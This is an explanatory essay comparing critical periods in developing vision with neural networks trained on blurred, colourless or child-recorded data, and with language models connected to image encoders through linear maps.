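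Another comparison was fairer to the hypothesis. Two networks trained for 500 epochs on the same random mixture, but one of them first trained for an extra 250 epochs on blurred faces. The extra training made that network worse. Another test used shrunken faces instead of blurred ones, because a distant face looks small rather than out of focus. The network that had seen only clear faces did better than the blur-first network at every size. Its detectors were also more useful for recognising new people and indoor scenes, although broad detectors were supposed to help with such tasks.

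Sinha's group now accepts part of this criticism. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha (2025), in *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development*, trained AlexNet on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Of the four schedules they compared, 50 epochs of blurred pictures followed by 50 of clear ones gave the best results across clear and blurred tests. But they acknowledge that mixing the two throughout training has worked better for recognising objects. They also cite work by Hojin Jang and Frank Tong in which starting with blur helped a lot with faces but very little with other objects.

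A baby cannot mix blurred and sharp images, because her eyes determine the order in which they arrive. But a late-sighted child sees things at many distances and in poor light, so she does get a mixture, which the network results suggest should help her.

The hypothesis also fits the patients badly. The best evidence for lasting problems with faces comes from Canadian patients who had surgery in their first months, and Maurer's group found that such babies have a newborn's acuity when they first get a focused view. Vogelsang and colleagues say the abnormally high acuity is in the retina, so the eye may have been sending detail that the cortex could not yet use. But the cortex would then still have had a coarse picture, as a newborn's does. The babies' acuity improved unusually fast, so their blurred period may have been short, but a short blurred period was enough for the networks.

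Children who have surgery later are a better match, though not a close one. The Indian children treated after age eight ended up seeing detail roughly three times finer than a newborn can. Most sighted babies pass that level within months, but these children stayed there and experienced more blur than anyone with normal sight.

### Starting without colour

The case for colour is stronger, partly because it includes an experiment on children. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues*, tested ten late-sighted children several months or years after surgery. The children were markedly worse at recognising pictures without colour, while sighted children of the same age did equally well with or without it. The boy who took a blue bottle for his friend in a blue shirt seems to have relied on colour in the same way.

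Late-sighted children could also rely on colour because they see outlines poorly, regardless of the order in which visual input arrived. If a cup and a shoe both look blurred, colour may be the best way to tell them apart. And if sighted children recognise nearly every picture in colour, the test may be too easy to reveal a small drop in black and white. The experiment shows that late-sighted children rely on colour more than others do, but it can't show why.

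MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color* describes three ways of training AlexNet. One network trained on grey pictures and then colour ones, the order in which a baby sees them. It could recognise objects in both, and still recognised them when the researchers changed the colours. A second trained only on colour pictures, like those a newly sighted child sees, and did badly with grey pictures and altered colours. The third trained on colour pictures and then grey ones, and was less accurate on grey pictures than the first network.

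This last result is the best evidence that order matters. Networks tend to forget what they learned early, so one would expect the network that had just trained on grey pictures to be the best at them. To explain the result, the researchers looked inside the networks. Those that started with grey pictures learned to use brightness and changed little when training switched to colour, because using brightness already worked. Those that started with colour shifted towards brightness later, but not far enough.

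In the 2025 simulations, a network trained only on grey pictures also recognised objects well in colour ones. This makes sense, because a colour picture contains all the light and dark of a grey one. But a network trained only on blurred pictures did poorly on clear ones. This difference may be why starting with grey pictures has held up better in simulations than starting with blur.

The idea may extend to movement. Vogelsang (2025) reports that networks trained first on videos blurred over time learned to combine information over longer periods, and that they kept this ability and generalised better after switching to clear videos.

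### Two pathways, and a failure to group

A newborn's sight is both blurred and colourless. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* proposes that this combination helps to divide the visual system into magnocellular cells, which respond to coarse patterns and hardly at all to colour, and parvocellular cells, which respond to finer detail and, in most cases, to colour. Perhaps the cells that specialise early become tuned to what a newborn can see, and the others become tuned to detail and colour when these become available.

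To test this, the researchers trained AlexNet for 100 epochs on blurred grey pictures and then for another 100 on sharp colour ones. Many of its first-layer detectors, like magnocellular cells, became tuned to coarse, colourless patterns. A network trained on sharp colour pictures for all 200 epochs developed no such group.

The researchers then showed both networks pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin. People mostly identify such pictures by the outline. The network with the baby-like schedule used the outline much more often than the other network did, but it lost this tendency when the researchers removed the quarter of its detectors least sensitive to colour. Removing the same number of the most colour-sensitive detectors had no comparable effect.

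A sequence of inputs can produce something like the two pathways in a network, but it is doubtful that this happens in a baby. The division is already present in the cells that carry signals out of the retina, where it is unlikely to result from learning to recognise objects.

The hypothesis should also help to explain why late-sighted children have trouble seeing how things group together. The children who could not tell which way a grid of light and dark squares ran also had trouble when Vogelsang and colleagues showed them grids in which alternate rows contained different shapes, arrays with uneven gaps, and figures whose parts were either joined or separate. They made no clear progress on these either. They did best with the uneven gaps, but were hardly better at them a month after surgery than before it.

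The children were last tested about four months after surgery. That is too early to call the deficit permanent, because S.K. needed a year and a half to make good progress with still pictures, but the tests do show that the children do not learn grouping as quickly as they learn to match touch to sight.

The researchers then compared a network trained first on blurred pictures with one trained only on clear ones. When a picture's outline and texture conflicted, the blur-first network's correct answers followed the outline 66% of the time, compared with 46% for the other. But both networks scored low on a test of whether they treated a grid of grouped rows as more similar to horizontal bars than to vertical ones, and starting with blur made little difference. These networks therefore provide no evidence that missing the blurred stage is what keeps late-sighted children from grouping.

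### Networks that never recover from blur

In other experiments, early blur did lasting harm to networks. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained a convolutional network to sort photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten kinds of object. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each picture to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroyed the detail. After a number of epochs, they switched to clear pictures for 160 more epochs, the same number they gave a network that had never seen blur.

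If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up, and it made up to three times as many errors. When the researchers blurred the pictures for only 40 epochs and varied when the blur began, the harm was greatest around epoch 30, when the network would normally be improving fastest. Blur that came late had almost no effect. The curves look much like those for kittens with one eye closed.

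However, the network recovered fully after a period of training on upside-down pictures or swapped labels. Pure noise also harmed it less than blur did. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about real pictures from noise, but learns from blur that they contain no fine detail. They compare a network trained on noise to animals raised in darkness, whose critical period lasts longer.

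By this standard, a dense cataract is closer to noise than to blur, because it lets no patterns through. The blurred pictures are more like the normal vision of newborns, who recover from it.

| | Face networks (2018 and 2019) | Object networks (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Detail left by the blur | About 12 × 12 pixels | 8 × 8 pixels |
| Length of early blur | 250 epochs | Varied; lasting harm after 40 to 60 |
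| Clear training afterwards | 250 epochs | 160 epochs |
| Test pictures | Clear to heavily blurred | Clear |
| Effect on clear pictures | Somewhat worse | Up to three times the errors |
| Effect on blurred pictures | Better | Not measured |

The face and object experiments contradict each other much less when both are judged on the same kind of pictures. On clear pictures, early blur made both kinds of network worse. Vogelsang and colleagues called it a benefit because they also counted performance on blurred pictures, which Achille's group did not. The length of the blur matters too. A brief period was enough to broaden the detectors in the face network, and the object network could recover from a brief period, so a short blurred stage might do some good and little harm. None of these experiments measured the ability to notice how the features of a face are spaced, which the cataract patients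 lack.

The National Eye Institute suggests that children might benefit if their sight improved more gradually after cataract surgery. But if Achille's networks are the better guide, deliberately prolonging the blur could harm the children. The simulations are much too weak to justify trying this approach.

### How a critical period can arise without biology

Artificial networks have no inhibitory cells to mature and no perineuronal nets to hold their connections in place, so something else must stop these networks from recovering. Achille and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring how much each connection matters. Changing a connection's strength by a small amount δ changes the network's answers by roughly F × δ², where F is the Fisher information, so a connection with a low F matters little.

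The total F rose steeply early in training and then fell, even as accuracy kept improving. The network was most easily harmed when F was high. In a normally trained network, the output came to depend mostly on the middle layers. Blur left those layers with little to detect, so the output depended more on the top layers instead. This dependence shifted back to the middle layers if the blur ended early, but if it ended late, the shift didn't happen and the middle layers remained underdeveloped.

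A simpler reason the network stays stuck is that its learning rate falls during training. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the connections. Engineers usually lower it as training goes on, and Achille's group lowered it by 3% per epoch. When training switched to clear pictures after 100 epochs of blur, the steps were therefore about a twentieth of their original size (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

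Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment but reset the learning rate to its starting value when the blur ended. This closed almost the whole gap. Achille and colleagues had argued that a falling rate could not be the cause, because they also found a critical period with a constant rate. But that rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of their usual starting rate, so those networks were making small updates throughout training.

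The damage described as permanent was therefore permanent only under a particular training schedule. Similarly, the mice with a weak eye stayed impaired only until an injection silenced the stronger eye.

Pawlak found that a network that started with only 1,000 clear pictures, 2% of the full set, ended up further behind than networks that started with blurred or noisy versions of the whole set. Resetting the learning rate closed this gap completely, but it may work less well when only some categories start out blurred. In that case, the network confused the affected categories with similar ones, and its overall accuracy could stay high enough to hide the problem.

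### Learning from two inputs

A critical period can also arise because one input affects how well a network learns from another. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) explain this in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, using networks simple enough to analyze by hand.

Suppose a single-layer network has two unrelated inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Training moves w₂ towards the value that best predicts the answer, at a speed that doesn't depend on w₁. Switching off the first input for a while therefore doesn't change how quickly the network learns to use the second.

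With a second layer, both inputs pass through a shared connection of strength b, and the output is b(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂). Each training step changes a₂ by an amount proportional to b, so if b is 0.1 instead of 1, a₂ initially grows ten times more slowly. A strong first input makes b grow, which helps the network learn from the second input too. If the first input is switched off early, b stays small and the second input goes unused for longer. In one of their simulations, removing a strong input kept the network from learning to use another useful input early in training.

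Simple networks like this eventually find the best solution anyway. Realistic ones may not, because each unit's response isn't a plain sum of its inputs, so training can get stuck on a poor solution. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2024), by the same researchers, develops the mathematics further.

They tested realistic networks by cutting each photograph in half and feeding the halves into separate pathways that later joined, a bit like two eyes. They blurred the right half for the first part of training, then trained the network on clear pictures for 180 more epochs. To see which half a unit depended on, they held one half fixed, varied the other, and measured how much the unit's response changed. After a long enough period of blur, the units depended only on the left half, even though the right half was now just as informative. Hubel and Wiesel saw the same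 thing in animals with one eye closed, and the reason is likely similar too. When the clear half already gives the correct answer, little error is left to train the other pathway.

In another experiment, both halves of each image were clear, but early in training they came from different photographs. The network learned to use each half but not to combine them, and later training on matching halves did not fix this. Similarly, monkeys whose eyes point in different directions develop cells that are each driven by one eye or the other. The loss of accuracy was modest, because one half of a photograph is usually enough to recognise a truck. The loss was much larger, up to 20%, when the network had to identify an action from two video frames after early training on frames from different videos, because a single frame often doesn't show which way someone is moving.

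Early mismatches did far less damage when the researchers changed the task. They hid parts of both frames and trained the network to fill in what was missing, which it could do better by using one frame to complete the other. So whether a network has a critical period depends on the task it is trained on, as well as on the data and the learning rate.

People seem less fragile than these networks, since at least two of Held's patients learned to match touch to sight within about a week. The automatic link between touch and visual space is a closer parallel to the networks, because people who miss early vision never seem to acquire it.

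### Networks that have learned too much already

A network can lose plasticity even without bad input. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, such as telling apart one pair of ImageNet categories after another. Every task was new and the pictures were clear, but the networks gradually became worse at learning, until they did no better than a network with very few layers. Some units had stopped responding to anything, and many of the others had come to respond in much the same way as one another.

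Dohare's group kept the networks adaptable by continually resetting the connections of a few of the least-used units to random values. The usual training methods randomize connections only at the start, and the networks seem to lose this initial variety over time.

It is less clear how much this matters for large language models, which mostly train once on an enormous mixture and then go through shorter rounds of further training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Jacob Springer and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a model with a billion connections, one trained on 2.3 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) and the other on 3 trillion. After further training to follow instructions, the version that had seen more text scored over 2% worse on several standard tests.

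The problem arose because the language model had become so sensitive that changing it damaged what it had already learned. The blurred networks had almost the reverse problem, because they could not change enough. With a billion connections, the language model is also very small by current standards, so we can't tell from this result whether the largest models have the same problem.

Kleinman and colleagues warned in 2022 that if separate networks are trained on text and on images and joined later, the resulting model might never learn to combine the two properly. They were extrapolating from experiments that used two halves of a photograph or two frames of a video.

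### A timetable that works through the data

A newborn's immature retina is prior structure, because it comes from the body's timetable for growth rather than from visual experience. But it affects what she learns by changing the data she receives. Two children with identical brains who spent the same hours in the same room would learn from different images if one had newborn eyes and the other had mature ones.

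The effect of order makes it hard to tell how much of an ability comes from structure and how much from data. The networks trained on grey and colour pictures in opposite orders had the same design and were trained on the same kinds of picture, but they developed different abilities. Neither the design nor the amount of data explains the difference. A baby inherits the order, whereas an engineer chooses it for a network, along with a learning rate that sets how much the early pictures affect what the network learns.

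The evidence that order matters for people is moderate for colour and weak for blur. A learner also does not necessarily need to follow a baby's order to get its benefits. Networks that saw blurred and clear pictures shuffled together did better than those that saw the blurred ones first, so at least for blur, engineers can use more varied data instead of copying that order.

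## How much do artificial networks learn from the data a child or a chick receives?

The networks in those experiments mostly learned from collections of photographs that no animal sees. To find out how much a network can learn from an animal's experience, researchers have to train it on what the animal saw.

If a network that starts with no knowledge of objects matches an animal's performance after training on the animal's own visual input, the ability doesn't require innate knowledge of objects. The animal may still be born with such knowledge, since abilities that can be learned can also evolve. Failure is harder to interpret because the network may lack structure that the animal has, or the recording may leave out something the animal received, such as touch, the results of its own movements, or everything that happened while the camera was off.

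Networks that reach the same final performance can also differ in how much data they need. A network could recognise cups as well as a child does but need to see a thousand times as many cups to learn. How to count the data is also ambiguous, because engineers usually show a network the same recording many times.

### One object in a white box

In 2013 the psychologist Justin Wood reported on 35 chicks that hatched in darkness and then lived alone in chambers where the only objects were ones he showed on two screens. For the first week, each chick saw a single solid shape turning back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen sometimes showed that object while the other showed an unfamiliar one. Wood counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar object than near the unfamiliar one.

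*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chicks recognised their object from 11 new ranges of view. They did well even when the unfamiliar object was closer, pixel by pixel, to what they had seen before than the new view was, so they can't simply have been matching images.

A second experiment gave chicks much less to learn from. Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, raised ten chicks with three still images of one object, taken 15 degrees apart and changing once a second. Each chick then had 189 trials that paired its object, turned by up to 60 degrees in any direction, with an unfamiliar one. The chicks preferred their own object on 59% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The score is modest, but the test was hard because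 the unfamiliar object always appeared from the front, where it looked most like the images the chick knew.

The kind of input matters as well as the amount. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks learned to recognise objects that had surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects.

### The same box for a network

Wood's group rebuilt the chambers in a video-game engine to give networks the same visual experience as the chicks. They moved a simulated animal around inside, turned its head, and recorded what it would have seen. Then they trained networks on these images without labels for what the images showed.

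Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, used transformers, which cut a picture into small squares and learn from examples which squares to relate to which. Transformers lack the convolutional network's built-in assumption that a pattern is the same wherever it appears, so engineers generally expect them to need more data. Training made the transformer's responses more alike for images from the same 300 milliseconds and less alike for other images. Images that come close together in time usually show the same thing from slightly different angles, so timing replaced the labels used in ordinary training.

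After training on 80,000 images, the transformers recognised the object from new views at least as well as the chicks. A convolutional network trained with the same time-based learning rule did 7.3% better than the transformers. In the 2024 experiments, the networks that learned from timing also tended to perform worse on the views that were hard for the chicks.

The networks therefore reached the chicks' level, but it is less clear that they did so with the data a chick receives. Pandey and colleagues assume that a brain learns from about ten images a second. At that rate, 80,000 images amount to a little over two hours of looking, while a chick awake half the time takes in about three million in its first week. Their best network stopped improving at around 20,000 images. But the transformers went through their 80,000 images 100 times, for a total of eight million presentations. They were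 trained on less varied data than a chick gets in a week, but with more than twice as many presentations in total.

The researchers' test also gave the networks information that the chicks didn't have. A network can't walk over to a screen, so the researchers attached a simple classifier to each network and trained the classifier on labelled images of both objects. In the main test, they trained it on 11 of the 12 ranges of view and tested it on the last. The chicks had seen one object from one range, with no labels. The transformers still performed about as well as the chicks when the classifier was trained on a single range, but that training included labelled images of the unfamiliar object.

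The researchers also ran a test without labels. They trained an extra part of the network to redraw its input, using only images of the familiar object, and then compared how accurately it redrew the two objects. The convolutional network and three of the four transformers redrew the familiar object better, by a small margin that is very unlikely to be chance. A rough calculation from the reported statistics suggests that the convolutional network would redraw a random image of the familiar object more accurately than a random image of the other about 57% of the time. This figure suggests that the labels helped the networks a great deal, but it isn't comparable with a chick's score because a chick can look for many minutes before it settles.

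Built-in structure helped too. An untrained 34-layer convolutional network, with random connections, scored 76.1% with the labelled classifier, and training with the most successful method added only 4.2 percentage points. A four-layer network is better evidence for learning, because it scored 52.5% before training, which is close to guessing, and 77.2% afterward.

Chicks also differ from networks in needing to see objects move slowly and smoothly. If an object moves too fast, chicks remember it as distorted in the direction of motion. If it moves jerkily, they can fail even simple tests of colour and shape, though Wood and Wood's ten chicks did slightly better than guessing. Five kinds of network learned from separate still images, without using their order, and scored between 68.5% and 82.6%. So a network can match a chick's score by learning in a way that chicks apparently can't, and equal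 scores are weak evidence that the two learn alike.

Pandey, Wood and Wood acknowledge that their networks learned passively, while a chick chooses where to go and what to look at. If anything, this makes the networks' success more impressive, because an animal that explores can collect more useful views than a simulated one that wanders.

These experiments make a good case that a chick doesn't need to be born knowing how solid shapes look when they turn. It still needs an inborn tendency to stay near the first thing it sees. The networks lacked this tendency, and the classifier took its place.

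### Through a child's eyes

Researchers can't control everything a child sees, so they record some of it with head-mounted cameras. The first large collection of these recordings, SAYCam, contains 472 hours of video from three children, who each wore a camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

The early results were encouraging. In 2024 Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake reported that networks without strong built-in assumptions could learn useful visual features from a child's recordings. That year, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child and the words spoken around the child. Training made the network's responses to a frame and a sentence more alike if they had occurred together. For example, if a ball is often in view when someone says "ball", the network's responses to the word and the object gradually become more similar.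 After training, the network could match words to pictures, including pictures from outside the recordings. Vong and Lake later repeated this with two more children, though accuracy varied.

The next collection, BabyView, is much larger, but more hours alone did not make the method work better. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of network on 863 hours of it and tested them on nouns, adjectives and simple grammar. Both did little better than guessing. When trained on captioned photographs, the same designs performed nearly as well as a well-known network trained on pictures and text from the web.

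Lin and colleagues think the problem is that what people say to children rarely describes what the children are looking at. To measure this, they used an existing network to score how well each sentence fitted its image, then shuffled the sentences among the images and scored them again. The measure ranges from 0, if shuffling makes no difference, to 1, if it changes the scores completely. It was 0.916 for captioned photographs, 0.193 for instructional videos and 0.012 for BabyView.

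Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, separated learning to see from learning words. They used 2,441 hours of BabyView recordings from 48 children. In some of their networks, the visual part had already learned from about 1.7 billion internet pictures, while in others it had learned only from BabyView. The researchers then taught all the networks words from the same recordings and tested whether they could choose the right picture out of four for each of 60 common objects.

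The best network with internet-trained vision scored 81.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. The networks with BabyView-trained vision beat guessing when they had enough data, but scored far lower. The gap remained when the researchers took the test pictures from children's own videos, so it was not just because the other test pictures looked like internet pictures. The recordings therefore contain enough information to learn many nouns, provided the learner already has good vision.

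Only about a tenth of the sentences referred to something visible in the frame. When Frank and colleagues trained their best network on these alone, it scored 88.8% on this test, slightly higher than when they trained it on all the sentences. Toddlers are sensitive to what a speaker is attending to, which may help them pick out the useful sentences. The network had no such ability, so the researchers had to use another AI model to select them.

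To compare the networks with children, Frank's group assumed 4,000 waking hours a year, so the whole data set equals about seven months of experience. One-year-olds have had more than that but recognise few of the test words. Children learn extremely quickly in their second year, while the networks improve earlier but more gradually. At the same number of recorded hours, the best network is ahead of a one-year-old, but it had also learned from about 175 times as many internet pictures as BabyView has frames. It scored only 48% on a harder vocabulary test for children aged 5 to 12, partly because many of the words never came up in the recordings.

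The shape of the children's curve is hard to explain if word learning depends mainly on the amount of data, because a one-year-old has already heard plenty of words and seen plenty of cups. Frank and colleagues suggest that memory, attention, vision or social understanding may have to mature before a child can make full use of that data.

### A different network on the same video

If poor vision is the bottleneck, the cause could be the video or the networks. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the networks are partly the cause. The researchers trained a network with a new design on 868 hours of BabyView video, about three months of a child's waking life.

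The network receives one complete frame of video and a random tenth of another frame from less than half a second away, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, but only the few visible patches of the second show how things have moved. The network therefore has to learn how movement in one place predicts movement elsewhere.

Once the network is trained, the researchers can use it to find objects. They take a single frame and pretend that one small patch, say on a cup, has shifted. The network predicts what else would shift, and the parts predicted to move with the patch make up the cup. Ostrovsky thinks late-sighted people also rely on shared motion when they start to see whole objects.

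The network found objects about as well as several systems that had learned from pictures with hand-drawn outlines. Given views from two eyes, it correctly identified which of two points was farther away more than 90% of the time. It did almost as well on most tasks when trained on only 132 hours from a single child, even when it processed those hours just once, in roughly the order the child had experienced them.

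Performance dropped substantially when the researchers changed the design to hide equal shares of both frames instead of showing the first one whole. An existing video network, V-JEPA 2, also did worse on a test of simple physics after training on BabyView than in its standard version, which had been trained on far more varied video. So at least some of the earlier failures came from the structure of the networks, which could not extract all the useful information in the children's video.

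This still doesn't show that the network matches a child, because Aw and colleagues compared it with other AI systems and did not test children. Their physics test, on which it scored close to 100%, is also lenient. The test shows the network where a hand will end up, then counts its prediction of what happens to the objects as correct if that prediction is closer to the truth than a prediction that nothing moves.

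Aw and colleagues describe their network as nativist about machinery and empiricist about content. Its design, learning rule and procedure for nudging patches are built in, and everything it learns about cups comes from video. The procedure is a substantial addition because the researchers had to invent a separate way of probing the network for each task. They suggest that evolution might have supplied something similar as fixed circuits, which would take little space in a genome.

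### Noticing the impossible

Babies' reactions to impossible events are some of the best-known evidence that people have innate knowledge of objects. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) gave networks a version of the same test in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*.

They used V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. It learns from videos with parts hidden. One part of the network turns the video into a more abstract description, and another predicts the description of the hidden parts. Because it predicts descriptions instead of pixels, the network can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

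The researchers tested the network on pairs of videos that were the same except that something impossible happened in one of them, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. The network predicted each stretch of video from the frames before it, and the researchers counted a pair as correct if the prediction error was larger for the impossible video. The largest network got 98% of pairs right on a set of tests called IntPhys, but only 66% on a second set, GRASP, and 62% on a third, InfLevel. Networks that predicted pixels, and language models that accept video input, scored close to chance.

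Scores differ greatly between physical principles, which the averages don't show. The table gives the percentage of pairs that a slightly smaller version got right, with untrained networks' scores in brackets.

| Principle | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist | 86 (51) | 71 (54) | 72 (53) |
| Objects don't jump from place to place | 86 (51) | 65 (55) | Not reported |
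| Objects keep their shape | 84 (52) | Not reported | Not reported |
| Objects need support | Not reported | 98 (58) | Not reported |
| Unsupported objects fall | Not reported | 75 (55) | No reliable gain |
| Moving objects keep their course | Not reported | 62 (54) | Not reported |
| Solid objects don't pass through each other | Not reported | No reliable gain | No reliable gain |
| Objects affect each other when they collide | Not reported | No reliable gain | Not reported |
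| Objects keep their colour | Not reported | No reliable gain | Not reported |

These scores are also somewhat inflated because, for each principle, the researchers let the network look back on whatever amount of the video worked best.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that an understanding of physics doesn't require innate knowledge of objects. This seems right for the principle that hidden objects still exist, since the network started with random connections and improved on all three sets of tests. But it showed no reliable sign of learning solidity, which the classic experiment with babies also depends on. A four-month-old who is surprised when a screen swings through a hidden block has to expect both that the block is still there and that the screen can't pass through it.

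The model may have failed because collisions are rare in its videos, because it can remember only three or four seconds, or because it has never pushed anything. If one of these explanations is correct, the model lacks a kind of data or a longer memory, and knowledge of solidity doesn't have to be innate either. Still, the failure means the case against innate knowledge is incomplete.

A network trained on only 128 hours of different videos, less than a baby sees in its first month, scored above 70% on every principle in IntPhys. But the researchers replayed those videos until the network had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, so it saw each one about 2,000 times, while a baby sees each event once. The result shows that a small range of experience contains the information needed for this score, but leaves open whether any learner could extract it as quickly as a baby.

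A harder test gave much worse results. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA network on SAYCam and tested it on IntPhys2, which has more realistic lighting, moving shadows and sometimes a moving camera. The network scored 50%, the same as guessing, while people score 96%. Garrido's network, trained on 128 hours of video, scored 54%, and a V-JEPA 2 network trained on more than 10,000 times as much (1.73 million hours) scored no higher, at 52%.

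Su and colleagues suspect that a learner may need to connect what it sees with its own movements, but these results don't prove that video is the wrong kind of data. All the networks came from two closely related families of design, and the BabyView results show how much design can matter. The measure of surprise may also be noisy. In the two pairs of videos that Su's team examined closely, the error rose and fell in much the same way in the possible and the impossible video, so small fluctuations could decide which counted as more surprising.

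Showing that a network can learn a principle also doesn't show that animals learn it. A network trained only to predict what happens in videos should predict that hidden objects will vanish if they always vanished in its training videos. But *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) reports that chicks keep treating hidden objects as permanent even when their experience contradicts this. If so, chicks may have inherited this expectation even though they could have learned it.

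### Face detectors without faces

Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, tested whether a brain area that responds to faces contains machinery that only works on faces. A related idea, which many people would accept, is that such a response is a sign that evolution has prepared the brain for faces in particular.

Researchers trained networks that began with random connections to predict brain activity. Volunteers had viewed thousands of photographs in a scanner, and each network was trained to predict how every small piece of one brain area would respond to each photograph. The network for the fusiform face area developed units that responded to heads, although the training data had no labels showing which photographs contained them.

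The researchers then removed every picture of a person from the training set and trained a new network from scratch. It still had 1,935 units selective for heads, compared with 2,192 in the original, but they were less precise. A typical unit's response overlapped with the heads in a picture by about 0.08, down from 0.13, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Heads were still by far its preferred category, even when the researchers removed animals as well.

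The area probably responds to general patterns that faces happen to have. When the researchers searched for the image that most excited its units, they got concentric circles. A network can learn to detect such patterns from plates, wheels and clocks, and will then respond to the first face it is shown.

This makes a specialised brain area weaker evidence of innate knowledge. If a newborn's brain responded selectively to faces at first sight, the cause might be a general preference for certain curves rather than a template of a face. The same caution applies to the category patterns in the brains of two-month-olds.

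But experience with faces may still have influenced these networks indirectly. They learned from the brain responses of adults who had looked at faces all their lives, which may have shaped how their brains respond to plates and clocks. Khosla and Wehbe's results therefore show what the face area responds to, but not whether evolution or experience made it that way. The AlexNet that developed some face-selective units without seeing faces is a better test of where face selectivity comes from, because it learned from labelled photographs rather than from anyone's brain responses.

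## Can a model trained on text recognise the same things in images?

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. It may have been trained on thousands of sentences about squirrels but no pictures of them. Connecting such a model to images raises the same kind of question as Molyneux's, which is whether a system that has learned about things through one channel can recognise them through another.

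In a footnote to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that their theory predicts both the initial failure and the quick learning of Held's patients.

### Connecting two finished networks

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) ran the test on trained networks, which they froze to prevent further learning. The language model was GPT-J, which has about six billion connection strengths and had learned only from text. The image models, called encoders, turn a picture into lists of numbers called vectors.

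A linear map, about the simplest translator possible, connects an image encoder called BEIT to the language model GPT-J. BEIT describes each small patch of a picture with 1,024 numbers, while GPT-J receives each word as a vector of 4,096. The map calculates each of the 4,096 numbers as a weighted sum of the 1,024, and training can change only the weights. There are about 4.2 million of them, less than a thousandth of the number of connections in GPT-J. The map can rotate, stretch and mix the encoder's description, but it can't analyse the picture any further.

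To train the map, the researchers passed a picture through the encoder and the map, gave GPT-J the result as if it were the start of a sentence, and measured how well GPT-J predicted the picture's real caption. They adjusted the map's weights to make that caption more likely, and repeated this with about three million captioned pictures.

The encoders differed in how much language their training had included. CLIP had learned from pictures with captions, and NF-ResNet from pictures with category names. BEIT had learned only by predicting hidden parts of pictures, without any words. For comparison, the researchers used an encoder with random connections. They tested all four on 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and counted a caption as correct if it named the animal. The table also gives a score for how well captions of more varied pictures matched those people wrote.

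| Encoder | Language in its training | Named the animal | Caption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captions | 59% | 43.9 |
| NF-ResNet | Category names | 43% | 28.5 |
| BEIT | None | 13% | 18.9 |
| Untrained | None | 0.4% | 5.0 |

The untrained encoder's result shows that the map could not learn to name animals by itself. BEIT's score was more than 30 times higher, so some information did pass from BEIT to the language model, even though BEIT had been trained only on images and the language model only on text.

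Most of the information that reached the language model was about how things look. BEIT's vectors grouped animals by features such as flippers and habitat more than by species, so a caption might call a squirrel a rabbit. When a caption named the wrong animal, Merullo and colleagues compared it with the correct one on a list of 85 properties, such as having stripes or claws. The pairs of animals that BEIT's captions most often confused shared 62% of these properties on average, about the same as for CLIP (59%) and NF-ResNet (68%).

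The names were probably not lost in the mapping, because classifiers trained directly on BEIT's vectors also had trouble with fine categories. A version of BEIT with extra training in sorting pictures into named categories scored 45.3 on captions, slightly above CLIP, so the original BEIT had lacked training in the distinctions people make with words.

Resemblance was not enough for answering questions about a picture. After four worked examples, GPT-J answered 32% of questions correctly with input from BEIT and 37% with no picture. Even with CLIP, it reached only 40%. A language model can guess that a banana is yellow without seeing it, so a correct answer may not come from the picture. It can also add things that aren't there, such as a sandcastle when it receives "beach". Clarke had the same worry about whether newly sighted people's correct matches came from what they saw.

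*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested nine combinations of newer networks with a somewhat more flexible connector. Encoders trained with captions still did better. Their descriptions averaged 6.8 out of 10 for quality, compared with 4.4 for DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone.

The researchers also looked at what the connector had learned. For each patch of a picture, they searched about three million captions for the words whose vectors inside the language model were closest to the patch's. Another AI model then judged whether any of the five closest words described the patch. In most combinations, including those with DINOv2, 60% to 85% of patches passed. A patch of a church tower, for instance, was close to "clocks" in a caption about a large tower with clocks. A purely linear map did about as well.

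The closest vectors usually came from the language model's middle layers, where a word's vector reflects the sentence around it. The connector therefore seems to translate pictures into something more like the meanings of words in context than the meanings of words in isolation. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether these matches affect what the model writes about the picture.

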